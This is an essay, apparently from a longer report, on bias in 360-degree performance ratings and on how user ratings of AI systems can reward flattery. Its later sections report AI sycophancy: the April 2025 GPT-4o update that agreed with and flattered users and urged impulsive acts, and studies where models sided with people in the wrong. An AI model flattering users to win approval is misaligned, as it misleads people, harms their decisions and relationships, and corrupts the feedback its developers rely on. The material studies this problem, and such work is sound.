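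The purpose of a rating changes scores by about as much as the gap between subordinates and superiors in the military study. If a company compares subordinates' ratings for development with supervisors' ratings for pay, the two groups' averages could therefore converge, or even switch order, without anyone changing their opinion of the managers. Groups can be compared fairly only if they all rate for the same purpose.

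Ratings with consequences are also less repeatable, as Salgado and Moscoso's reliability figures suggested. One possible reason is that scores bunch at the top of the scale. If a supervisor gives nearly everyone a 4 or a 5, the scores barely distinguish better employees from worse ones. Another is that supervisors have different goals. One may inflate a weak employee's score to save a job while another deflates it to justify a dismissal, so their disagreement has little to do with what they observed.

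But high stakes do not always raise scores. A 1998 study by Tziner, Murphy and colleagues, which McNeal also reviews, found that raters were less lenient when they thought their ratings would influence important decisions than when they thought the ratings were inconsequential. The meta-analysis compared ratings made for different purposes, while Tziner and colleagues compared raters with different beliefs about an appraisal system. A supervisor who trusts the system may rate more carefully, yet still give higher ratings when they affect an employee's raise than when they are only for research. Telling raters that a review is important is therefore a different intervention from tying money to it.

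### Signed and anonymous ratings

Raters tend to give higher scores when they sign their names. In a 1994 field experiment by Antonioni, subordinates who signed their ratings of their managers gave higher scores than those who stayed anonymous. Managers thought better of the procedure when they knew who had said what, but subordinates were more comfortable being anonymous.

According to McNeal's review, Yun, Donahue and colleagues (2005) found that raters were also more lenient when they knew they would have to deliver the feedback in person. These experiments bear on the motive to avoid trouble more directly than the purpose studies do. Wanting to help a manager would not alone explain why signing matters, because a subordinate can help just as well without signing.

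Anonymous scores are not necessarily more accurate than signed ones, though. Signing can raise scores by making raters more timid, but it can also raise them by making raters more careful, since someone who may have to justify a low rating may check the evidence again first. An anonymous rater can use a low score to settle a grudge without being questioned. The average score alone does not show whether timidity or care raised the signed ratings.

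A 2016 study by Bernardin and colleagues leaves the same question open. It compared ratings made with and without a requirement that raters take responsibility for their ratings and discuss them with the ratee. Agreeable people's ratings differed from other people's only when there was no such requirement. Accountability may have made everyone careful, or it may have made disagreeable people as polite as agreeable ones.

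At the health care company, being identifiable cannot have been the main reason the groups' ratings differed. Employees could see their primary manager's scores but not which peer or direct report had given which score, yet managers gave the lowest ratings. A manager whose name is on a low score risks an awkward conversation, but a direct report risks much more, and a promise of anonymity may not remove the fear, especially in a small team where a manager can guess who wrote what.

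### Raters who are themselves rated, and raters chosen by the ratee

In many 360-degree programs, the raters are also rated. Two peers who rate each other have an obvious reason to be kind, but a person who has just received poor ratings might become stricter or resentful. McNeal's data did not support the related idea that high performers rate others more severely because they hold them to their own standard. A rater's generosity had almost no correlation with the rater's official annual performance rating (.02) or with the average score from the rater's own 360-degree review (.08).

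The rater's self-rating was the best predictor of generosity, with a correlation of .17. People who rated themselves highly also rated others highly, the opposite of what McNeal expected. The correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in generosity, and some people may simply favor the upper end of any scale. Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, use separate indexes for generosity toward oneself and toward peers. The distinction is useful because a high self-rating alone doesn't show whether a person is vain or gives everyone high marks. McNeal's correlations also don't show whether being reviewed makes a rater more generous, since they compare reviewed raters with one another and not with raters who were never reviewed.

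Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether people get higher ratings when they choose their own raters. *Use of Peer Ratings to Evaluate Physician Performance* (Ramsey et al., 1993) found that practicing doctors' ratings differed little whether the doctor or someone else picked the colleagues who rated them. *Factors That Might Undermine the Validity of Patient and Multi-Source Feedback* (Archer and McAvoy, 2011) studied doctors whose employers had referred them to a British assessment service because of concerns about their work. Colleagues chosen by these doctors gave higher ratings than colleagues chosen by the referring organization.

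The two results probably differ because the stakes were different. A doctor whose career is in danger has much more reason to seek out friendly raters than one in a routine review. The organization that made the referral may also have picked colleagues who shared its worries, so the higher scores were not necessarily the wrong ones. The equivalent risk for AI is that a developer picks which customers evaluate its model. This may be harmless when the developer is looking for faults to fix, but a serious problem when it puts the scores in a sales brochure.

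### When a higher average means leniency

Researchers often call the group that gives the highest scores the most lenient. To justify that, they would need to know what scores the behavior deserves. McNeal reviews several ways of finding out, and all have problems.

The simplest way to measure leniency is to compare the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, so that an average of 4 out of 5 counts as lenient. This assumes that the typical employee deserves a 3, but a company that recruits carefully, trains its staff and dismisses poor performers should expect better. Other researchers treat a cluster of high scores as a sign of leniency. But a good manager may have a team of strong performers, whose honest ratings would also cluster near the top.

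A better method is to measure the behavior itself. In 1986, Farh and Werbel compared students' ratings of their own classroom participation with how often they actually participated, which makes any exaggeration easy to see. But few of the qualities on a review form can be counted, and where a good count exists, an employer hardly needs the rating. Researchers can also ask a panel of experts to watch the same performance under ideal conditions and use the average of their ratings as the standard. That works for a recorded meeting or interview in a laboratory, but not for a manager's work over a whole year.

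Most studies of 360-degree reviews, McNeal's included, use the average of the other raters' scores as the benchmark instead. McNeal first averages the scores within each group and then averages the groups, so that having many generous direct reports doesn't inflate an employee's benchmark. This method shows only how generous each group is relative to the others. Suppose a manager's conduct deserves a 3, and the boss gives 4, the peers give 4 and the direct reports give 5. The benchmark for the boss is the average of the peers and the direct reports, or 4.5. The boss therefore appears half a point too severe, even though the boss's rating is a full point too high.

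Comparisons with the average avoid this problem when the people rating themselves are typical of the group they compare themselves with, because their true differences from the group's average must then cancel out. In that case, a clearly positive result, such as the one Zell and colleagues found, shows that the group as a whole overrates itself, but it doesn't identify which individuals are exaggerating. No such constraint applies when subordinates rate their managers from 1 to 5, since all the managers could deserve a 5.

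The studies of purpose and anonymity provide a different kind of evidence. If a supervisor gives the same employee a 4 for a pay decision and a 3 for a research project, at least one score is wrong, because the employee's work has not changed. The difference shows that something other than performance affects the scores. The 4 is probably inflated, but the difference alone doesn't establish the correct score.

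### Different behavior, different standards or deliberate inflation

There are three main explanations for one group's average rating being higher than another's. The groups may have seen different behavior. They may have seen the same behavior and judged it by different standards. Or one group may be giving higher ratings than it believes are deserved. Each explanation has a different remedy, and comparing averages can't show which explanation is correct.

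Subordinates and superiors in the military study may have rated the same officer differently for several reasons. The officer may be patient with subordinates and impatient with superiors, in which case both groups accurately report what they saw. Subordinates may also compare the officer with one or two earlier commanders, while superiors compare the officer with dozens of others of the same rank. And subordinates may hold back criticism. The link with deference to rank is easiest to explain if some of the inflation is deliberate, but the study can't show how much of the 0.26 points was.

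An AI system makes these explanations easier to test, because its operator can show the same output to different people. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to screen applicants. Leasing clerks rate the clarity of its letters 4.4 out of 5 on average, and applicants rate it 3.2. The clerks read every letter, including the friendly ones to successful applicants, while most of the applicants who respond were rejected. The clerks also know the landlord's rules, so they can fill in whatever a letter leaves out. And they know that the landlord, who paid for the agent, will see their names beside their scores.

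The landlord could investigate the gap of 1.2 points in steps, with invented results such as these:

| Change | Clerks | Applicants | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Both groups score the same 50 letters | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| An outside firm also collects the scores without names | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Showing both groups the same letters narrows the gap by 0.5 points, which came from differences in what they had read. Removing the names narrows it by another 0.3, which suggests the clerks had been protecting themselves or the landlord's purchase. The remaining 0.4 most likely reflects different standards of clarity. To check, the landlord could replace the question "How clear is this letter?" with "Does this letter give the reason for the decision?" If the clerks and applicants then agree, their disagreement was about what counts as clear.

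The order of the steps can affect these numbers. Clerks who fear the landlord may inflate their scores more for bad letters than for good ones, and removing the names first would then give a different split. Some deliberate inflation may also remain if the clerks don't believe the outside firm will keep their names secret. A careful operator would randomly assign different clerks to each condition instead of changing the conditions one after another, so that the effect of practice with the letters isn't confused with the effect of anonymity.

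Of the three explanations, only deliberate inflation clearly justifies a lower score. If the clerks give higher ratings because they also see the letters to successful applicants, lowering their ratings to match the applicants' would discard what they know about half of the agent's work.

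## Whether differences between groups are bias or information

Two groups can give the same average score and still disagree about who deserves the high scores. Peers may rank a firm's managers in one order and subordinates in another. If subordinates rate one manager lower than everyone else does, the employer has to decide whether the subordinates are wrong about that manager or know something the others don't.

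### Two ways to read a disagreement

Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, describe two positions. Under what they call the normative accuracy model, every manager has a true level of performance, and each rating mixes it with two kinds of error:

rating = true score + rater bias + random error

In this model, when two raters disagree, at least one of them is assumed to be mistaken. An opinion that only subordinates hold is then part of the bias term, and employers should try to remove it with better forms or rater training.

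Lance and colleagues call the alternative the ecological perspective, which comes from Gibson's work on visual perception. People notice what they can act on and what may affect them, so raters in different positions attend to different things. Lance and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who teaches an introductory class, works alongside other students and takes an advanced seminar. The student behaves differently in each setting, and the people in each setting want different things from the student. Their ratings can differ and all be accurate, because each describes a different part of the student's performance.

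Agreement between groups doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate. Lance and colleagues point out that raters may share a bias, and that something only one rater reports may be true. If every group favors tall managers, the groups will agree more closely, and an analyst who treats agreement as proof of accuracy will mistake the effect of height for better performance.

### How researchers divide up the variation

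To see how much is at stake, researchers split the variation in ratings into components. Suppose the average planning score at a firm is 3.5, and one subordinate gives a manager 4.0. The extra half point might consist of these parts:

| Component | Meaning in this case | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General performance | All groups think well of the manager | +0.4 |
| Dimension | All groups think the manager is especially good at planning | +0.1 |
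| Group | Subordinates think less of the manager than others do | −0.3 |
| Individual rater | This subordinate likes the manager more than other subordinates do | +0.5 |
| Residual | A slip or a passing mood | −0.2 |

The group component is called the **source effect**, and the individual component is called the **idiosyncratic rater effect**. Researchers can't determine either from a single rating, but across many managers each component has a variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the components are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance, so researchers can calculate what percentage each one contributes.

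The estimates come from comparing pairs of raters. Two subordinates who score the same managers on planning share the general, dimension and group components, while a subordinate and a boss share only the first two. If the two subordinates' scores correlate at .30, and a subordinate's and a boss's at .20, the group component accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores.

This comparison requires at least two raters from each group. Many older studies used one rater per group, or averaged each group's ratings before the analysis. The large group effects they reported could therefore have come from individual raters' opinions.

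### From no group effect to a large one

*Trait, Rater and Level Effects in 360-Degree Performance Ratings* (Mount, Judge and colleagues, 1998) avoided that problem with data on 2,350 managers. Each manager rated themselves and was rated by two bosses, two peers and two subordinates on three broad dimensions. The paper compared a statistical model with one factor for each group against a model with one factor for each of the seven raters, and the second model reproduced the observed correlations far better. It concluded that the differences came mainly from individual raters rather than from their level in the organization, and suggested giving managers each rater's scores separately instead of group averages.

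*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) estimated the effects of individual raters and groups of raters together. In two datasets, with 2,350 and 2,142 managers, individual raters accounted for an average of about 58% of the variation in ratings and groups for about 8%. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) went further and wrote that research had "disconfirmed" the group effect.

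Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, used some of the same data but reached a different result. They reanalyzed Mount's data on 2,350 managers and added data on 22,420 from the Center for Creative Leadership, again with seven raters each.

| Component | Scullen and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General performance | 13.5% | 3.5% |
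| Dimensions | 9.5% | 7% |
| Groups | 8% | 22% |
| Individual raters | 58% | 55% |
| Residual | 14.5% | 14.5% |

(The averages add up to slightly more than 100%.) The two analyses agree that individual opinion is by far the largest component, but they differ on groups and on general performance.

### Why the models disagree

The group model that Mount and colleagues tested was unlikely to fit, because it required two peers to have exactly the same overall impression of every manager, which nobody expects. Their preferred model let the seven raters' impressions correlate freely. If two bosses tended to see managers alike, those correlations would include the similarity, but nobody had analyzed it.

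In Hoffman and colleagues' model, each rater has a separate impression that partly reflects a view common to the rater's group. This model fitted both sets of data as well as Mount's did, and it described the 21 correlations among the raters' impressions with only 12 numbers. The equal fit doesn't refute Mount's model, but it means that group views can describe the same pattern with fewer numbers.

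Hoffman and colleagues' disagreement with Scullen and colleagues is more technical. Scullen's method has no separate factor for each rater's impression and treats the similarity among one rater's scores as leftover correlation. Earlier work by Lance and others had shown that when rater effects are strong and overlap, this method counts some of them as the ratee's performance. Hoffman and colleagues think this made general performance look too large and group effects too small.

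In Hoffman's model, the views of supervisors, peers and subordinates overlap a great deal. After correction for individual noise, supervisors' and peers' views correlated at .86, peers' and subordinates' at .69, and supervisors' and subordinates' at .55. Self-ratings correlated with the other groups' views at only about .19. Some of the 22% is therefore shared between groups.

The correlations between supervisors, peers and subordinates average .70. By a rough calculation, if each group's view consists of a part common to all three and a part of its own, about 70% of it is common. About 15 of the 22 percentage points would then move to general performance, raising it to about 19%, and about 7 would remain for the group's own view. That 7% is close to Scullen's 8%, so much of the dispute concerns what to call the overlap between the groups' views.

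The totals support the same conclusion. Viswesvaran and colleagues' 2005 analysis, which assumed no group effects, attributed 27% of the variation to what different raters have in common, compared with 31% in Scullen's analysis and 32% in Hoffman's.

### Whether raters in the same group agree more

Critics of group effects object that raters at the same level disagree with one another as much as with raters at other levels. LeBreton and colleagues reported this in 2003, using several measures of agreement. If this is true, subordinates have different individual opinions and no shared view to protect.

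The correlations that Hoffman and colleagues published for their 22,420 managers allow a direct check. These are the averages for two people scoring the same manager on the same dimension:

| Pair of raters | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two bosses | .32 |
| Two subordinates | .29 |
| Two peers | .25 |
| Boss and peer | .24 |
| Peer and subordinate | .19 |
| Boss and subordinate | .18 |

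The objection holds for peers, who agree with bosses almost exactly as well as with one another, but not for subordinates, who agree with one another clearly better than with bosses or peers. Averaged over all the pairs, the gap between same-group and different-group agreement is about .08, which again puts the distinct group component at about 8%.

The group component, at 8%, matters little when a manager has four subordinates. Individual opinion and residual error together account for about 70% of the variation in one rating, and averaging four ratings reduces that to about 17 points, twice the group component. With about ten raters, the two are roughly equal. With the thousands of users who may rate an AI system, individual opinion and error nearly average out, so it matters much more what the group component contains.

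### Estimating all the components together

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (2020), argued that every earlier study had left out some component, which then distorted the others. They also criticized Hoffman and colleagues for picking two raters at random from each group, since a different draw might give different results. Jackson's team used a Bayesian form of generalizability theory, which estimates all the components at once and can handle the uneven overlap in real programs, where one rater may assess several managers and another only one.

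The first sample came from a British manufacturer, where 1,495 people rated 392 managers. The raters were senior managers, colleagues, direct reports, other stakeholders and the managers themselves, with about two raters in each group apart from the self-ratings. The form covered four dimensions: teamwork, organizational citizenship, focus on results and motivation. The second sample had 342 managers and 2,636 raters from several organizations, and its form covered 24 dimensions.

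| Component in the first sample | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Ratee: all groups rate some managers higher | 20.4% |
| Group average: some groups rate all managers higher | 20.6% |
| Ratee by group: a group rates a particular manager higher | 19.2% |
| Individual rater's generosity | 4.4% |
| Individual rater's view of a particular manager | 6.1% |
| Manager's standing on a dimension | 0.9% |
| Particular questions, smaller effects and residual | 28.4% |

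Only the ratee-by-group component is relevant to the dispute over bias and information. Differences in the group average show that some groups rate more generously than others, but not which managers are better. Studies based on correlations cannot detect these differences. In the second sample, the group average was only 6.0% and the ratee-by-group component 9.9%, so these shares vary a lot from one program to another.

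A manager's standing on a particular dimension accounted for only about 1% of the variation in both samples. The gap between groups also changed little from one dimension to the next, and this effect was below 2% in both samples. This counts against the view of some psychologists that groups disagree because each uses the dimensions differently, with bosses, for example, giving more weight to results and peers to cooperation. Each group seems to form an overall impression of a manager and apply it to every dimension. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend reporting one score from each group and one overall score, and no scores for dimensions.

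When people rate an AI system's accuracy, courtesy and clarity separately, their scores may repeat one another in the same way. If they give low scores for everything, their low score for accuracy is weak evidence that the system makes factual errors.

### The same ratings can look reliable or unreliable

Reliability, in this method, is the wanted share of the variation:

reliability = wanted variation ÷ (wanted variation + error)

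The data cannot determine whether differences between groups are error or signal, because that depends on the employer's purpose. They are error if the employer needs one score that would be the same whichever group supplied it, and signal if the employer wants to know how each group sees the manager. For dimension scores, treating the differences as signal rather than error raises the reliability from .31 to .82 in the first sample and from .59 to .93 in the second.

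The larger figures are somewhat inflated because they also count a group's general generosity as signal. Without the group averages, the two reliabilities in the first sample would be roughly .41 and .77, so the choice between them still makes a large difference. That choice depends on whether the group's view is information, which the reliability was supposed to help determine.

The .77 also casts doubt on the analysis, because it would mean that two raters from the same group agree much more closely than the .30 to .50 found in earlier research. This may be partly because Jackson and colleagues rescaled the rater components to allow for the uneven overlap between raters and managers, so their small figures for individual raters are not directly comparable with Hoffman's 55%. A later paper by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects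 Impact Reliability*, reanalyzed only the supervisors' ratings from the same two samples and attributed more than 49% of the variation to rater-related effects. The 2020 study is good evidence that groups differ and that dimensions matter little, but weaker evidence that individual opinions are unimportant.

Differences between individual raters may also be bias or information. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2000 that employers should count all such differences as error. Murphy and DeShon replied that raters' views of an employee may differ for meaningful reasons, such as their position or their relationship with the employee. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two supervisors, one who mostly sees an employee with clients and another who mostly sees the same employee handling logistics. Their ratings may differ because the employee really is better at one than the other. Research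 on specialized jobs in fields such as health care and occupational safety supports Murphy and DeShon's view to some extent. In these studies, two raters typically watch the same person at the same time, and provisional estimates put their agreement at around .8. If agreement is that much higher when raters see the same behavior, raters ordinarily disagree in part, probably, because they see different behavior.

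### Checking a group's view against outside evidence

Variance shares show how large a group's distinct view is, but a shared prejudice and a shared insight would produce the same share. To tell them apart, researchers need a measure of the person being rated that doesn't come from the raters. If subordinates' distinct view is only bias, it should be unrelated to how well a manager does on an independent test.

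Lance and others tried this in 1992 with 261 US Air Force mechanics, using ratings from supervisors, peers and the mechanics themselves. Of 16 correlations between the groups' views and outside measures such as job knowledge and technical school grades, eight were statistically significant in the predicted direction. A 2006 study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties gave similar results. These results are hard to explain if the groups' views are pure bias. But the studies did not test whether different groups' views were related to different skills, so the groups might all have been reporting the same thing.

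Hoffman and Woehr (2009), in *Disentangling the Meaning of Multisource Performance Rating Source and Dimension Factors*, tested that with 404 working managers who were starting an executive MBA. The managers went through an assessment center, a set of simulated work tasks that trained assessors score. They played out two difficult meetings, took part in a group discussion with no appointed leader, and worked through a senior manager's in-tray. Separately, their supervisors, peers and subordinates rated them at work. The table gives the correlation between each group's overall view and the assessors' scores:

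| Group's view | Technical skill | Interpersonal skill | Leadership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors | .19 | .13 | .13 |
| Peers | .13 | .23 | .16 |
| Subordinates | .17 | .06 | .29 |

Subordinates' views were more closely related to leadership than those of either other group. Peers' views were more closely related to interpersonal skill than subordinates' views were. The groups did not differ reliably in how closely their views were related to technical skill. The results fit the idea that each group forms one overall impression, based more heavily on the skills that matter to it or that it sees most often. The study could not show which of those two reasons applied.

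The correlations are small. Even the largest, .29, means subordinates' views and the assessors' leadership scores share only about 8% of their variation. Personality and intelligence tests had almost no relation to any group's view. The analysis did not separate a group's view from those of its individual members, and each manager had only one supervisor. Still, the assessors did not know what the managers' colleagues thought, and a shared prejudice among subordinates would not easily explain why their views were related to leadership scores in particular.

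### Executives and their boards

*Does What Others Can(not) See Really Matter?* (Loignon, Fleenor and colleagues, 2024) studied 491 senior executives on a leadership course. Ratings came from 2,118 direct reports, 1,701 peers, 474 superiors and 368 board members, who scored how well the executive resolved conflicts, set clear objectives and understood the business. The statistical model used the superior's rating as its reference point and estimated what each of the other groups added to it. It also isolated what the other raters shared with one another but not with the executive's self-rating.

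The executives and their teams then rated the performance of the executive's division and the team's psychological safety (how safe people felt taking risks). Team members also said whom they saw as informal leaders, and the executives reported their own well-being.

Direct reports' distinct view predicted outcomes more consistently than that of any other group of raters. It predicted division performance and psychological safety for all three skills, with standardized coefficients between .24 and .51. (At .51, a view one standard deviation higher goes with an outcome about half a standard deviation higher.) It also predicted informal leadership for two of the skills. Peers' distinct view predicted only informal leadership, and only for business understanding. Board members' distinct view did not positively predict any outcome. Executives reported lower well-being when the board rated their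 understanding of the business higher than other raters did.

The view that the other raters shared, separate from the executive's own, also predicted better division performance for all three skills, with coefficients from .22 to .42. Loignon and colleagues had expected it to predict worse performance, because such views can reveal an executive's blind spots. A report that kept only the differences between groups would therefore lose useful information, as would one that kept only the average.

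The direct reports' success in predicting the outcomes is less impressive than it looks, because many of them were probably also members of the teams that rated those outcomes. Someone who admires an executive may rate both the executive and, later, the division highly. Similarly, the executives' distinct view of themselves predicted their well-being, which they also reported themselves, but not their divisions' performance. Board members apparently did not rate the outcomes, so they had no such advantage, and the study cannot show that they know less about executives than direct reports do.

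Loignon and colleagues also tested whether it matters how easily a group can observe a skill. Four researchers scored each skill's visibility to each group from 1 to 5. The results did not support the predictions that, for more visible skills, what the groups agree on would account for more of the variation in ratings and predict the outcomes better. Instead, some of the distinct views accounted for more of the variation when skills were more visible, especially executives' views of themselves. Peers also predicted the outcomes better for these skills, while direct reports and the other raters' common view predicted them worse.

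This suggests that the groups may still not agree even if everyone sees more of a leader's work, since people can care about different parts of the same conduct. But the evidence on prediction is thin. It comes from 72 estimates across three skills and four outcomes, and a single large coefficient, for peers and informal leadership, accounts for about 70% of the peers' total contribution.

The evidence suggests that group differences contain some information, at least for subordinates, but it does not support treating every group difference as valid. At least one of Lance, Hoffman and Woehr co-wrote each of these tests against outside measures, so replications by other researchers would be valuable.

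### Checking a group's rating of an AI system

An operator can run the same kind of test on ratings of an AI system, often more easily than an employer can. Suppose the landlord's clerks and applicants both score 1,000 rejection letters from the AI screening agent. The landlord takes the letters that clerks scored about 4 out of 5 and separates those that applicants scored below 3 from the rest. An auditor who hasn't seen the scores then compares each letter with the applicant's file.

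If the auditor finds factual errors in 18% of the letters that applicants scored low and in 6% of the others, the applicants noticed something that the clerks missed. Dismissing their scores as bitterness about being rejected would hide a real fault. If the error rate is 6% in both sets, the low scores are not evidence of factual errors, and the landlord shouldn't retrain the agent as if they were.

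Even if an audit of facts finds no difference, the applicants may not be biased, because they may have objected to a cold or condescending tone, which such an audit cannot detect. To check, the landlord could ask people with no connection to the building to judge the tone of the letters without seeing anyone's scores. Likewise, if clerks like some letters much more than applicants do, the landlord should find out whether those letters are more accurate or merely quicker to approve.

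The outside measure should come from people other than those whose ratings are in question, or the result will have the same weakness as the executives' study. The measure also has to concern something the group could know about. A landlord who checks clerks' and applicants' scores only against how quickly apartments fill might find that only the clerks' opinions predict it. That would not show whether the agent had read the applicants' files correctly.

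## What users' ratings of AI reward and miss

An auditor can check a rejection letter against the applicant's file, but has no similar record for most of what a chatbot writes. Developers therefore rely heavily on the judgment of users, who are numerous and easy to ask.

### How developers collect ratings, and from whom

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. Some occasionally show two replies and ask the user to pick one. Developers also run surveys and track whether people keep using a system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns when it tests a new model with a small number of users.

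A developer who tracks only the length of conversations can miss differences in user satisfaction. In the user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday matters with several versions of a chatbot. They rated their satisfaction with a version designed to be objective at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, but their discussions with the two were about equally long (3.57 and 3.38 rounds, respectively).

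Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Anthropic warns that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 900 are satisfactory, 60 are excellent and 40 go badly, and that users rate 1% of the satisfactory ones, 20% of the excellent ones and 30% of the bad ones. The developer receives 33 ratings, 12 of them negative, which suggests that more than a third of conversations go badly when only 4% do. This distortion matters less when a developer compares two versions of a model, provided that the same kinds of people rate both and have the same rating habits.

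### From a rating to a reward

Developers use ratings for training through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring process gives each reply a number called the reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. People can't score every reply themselves, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people would choose. A common version assigns each reply a score such that

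probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 73% of people prefer reply A to reply B, A's score has to be about one point higher than B's. The score depends only on how often people prefer a reply, so one they prefer because it is correct gets the same reward as one they prefer equally often because it is flattering.

Developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. How much each one counts can change which reply the model learns to give. Take two invented replies to someone who has shared a business plan:

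| Reply | Quality | Liking | Total at 80% quality, 20% liking | Total at 60% quality, 40% liking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points out a serious flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With the first set of weights, training favors the reply that points out the flaw, but with the second it favors praise, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

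### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse. Because the company changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

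Before release, the model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it went with the users.

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to withdraw the whole update and restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added tests for sycophancy, and it now says it will block a launch over a behavior problem even when users in a trial like the model.

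The trial with users had little chance of revealing the fault, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. A second group of users with the same tastes as the first will only confirm the first group's preferences. The expert testers were looking for different things, so their disagreement with the users was informative in this case.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

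OpenAI's account covers a single product and comes from the company responsible for it. Experiments give better evidence that flattery itself raises ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice about conflicts with other people. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

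They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either defended or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

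Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was after the flattering reply than after the critical one:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
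| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The last row combines three questions about whether participants should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Developers can't detect this omission from a user's rating, since the other person never sees the conversation and can't rate it.

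In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more and rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who thought an AI had written it. But the flattery changed both groups' views of the conflict about equally. Thinking less of an AI adviser apparently does not protect people from its flattery, so low ratings for AI advice in general would not show that users had become harder to mislead.

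The experiments compare praise with condemnation, so some of the gap in ratings may come from dislike of a chatbot that tells people they acted immorally. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. They also had only one side of each real conflict, so it is unclear who was in the right, and some participants may have had good reason to be less willing to apologize. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of harm because the forum's users had at least reached a verdict on them.

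### Whether users want flattery

In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. Participants could evidently distinguish whether a chatbot was pleasant to talk to from whether it gave good advice, but a developer who records only which system they preferred will miss this.

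More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the ordinary chatbot had the highest average ratings for satisfaction and trust, ahead of two versions deliberately made sycophantic. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic in other tests, so more flattery may not have been able to raise ratings much further.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the experiments on personal conflicts. Participants talked to chatbots built to be more or less sycophantic and easily noticed the difference (d = 2.32), but how sycophantic they found a chatbot was almost unrelated to whether they intended to use it (−.01). The parts of sycophancy differed in how they related to trust: people who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less (−.26 to −.34), people who found it excited and enthusiastic trusted it more (about .25), and uncritical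 agreement made little difference.

The two sets of results are compatible if flattery works best when people don't recognize it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who mistakes agreement for sound judgment will rate the chatbot highly and won't report it as uncritical on a questionnaire. Neither study tested this interpretation, but it suggests that asking users whether a system flatters them will miss successful flattery and detect only clumsy attempts.

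Some users do object to sycophancy without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in 9.46% of them, such as that it endorses harmful thoughts and bad decisions. Another 1.29% reported that it had damaged their trust, while some users welcomed it. People who write about the subject in public are not a random sample of users, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common each opinion is.

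### Ratings of conversations that users may regret

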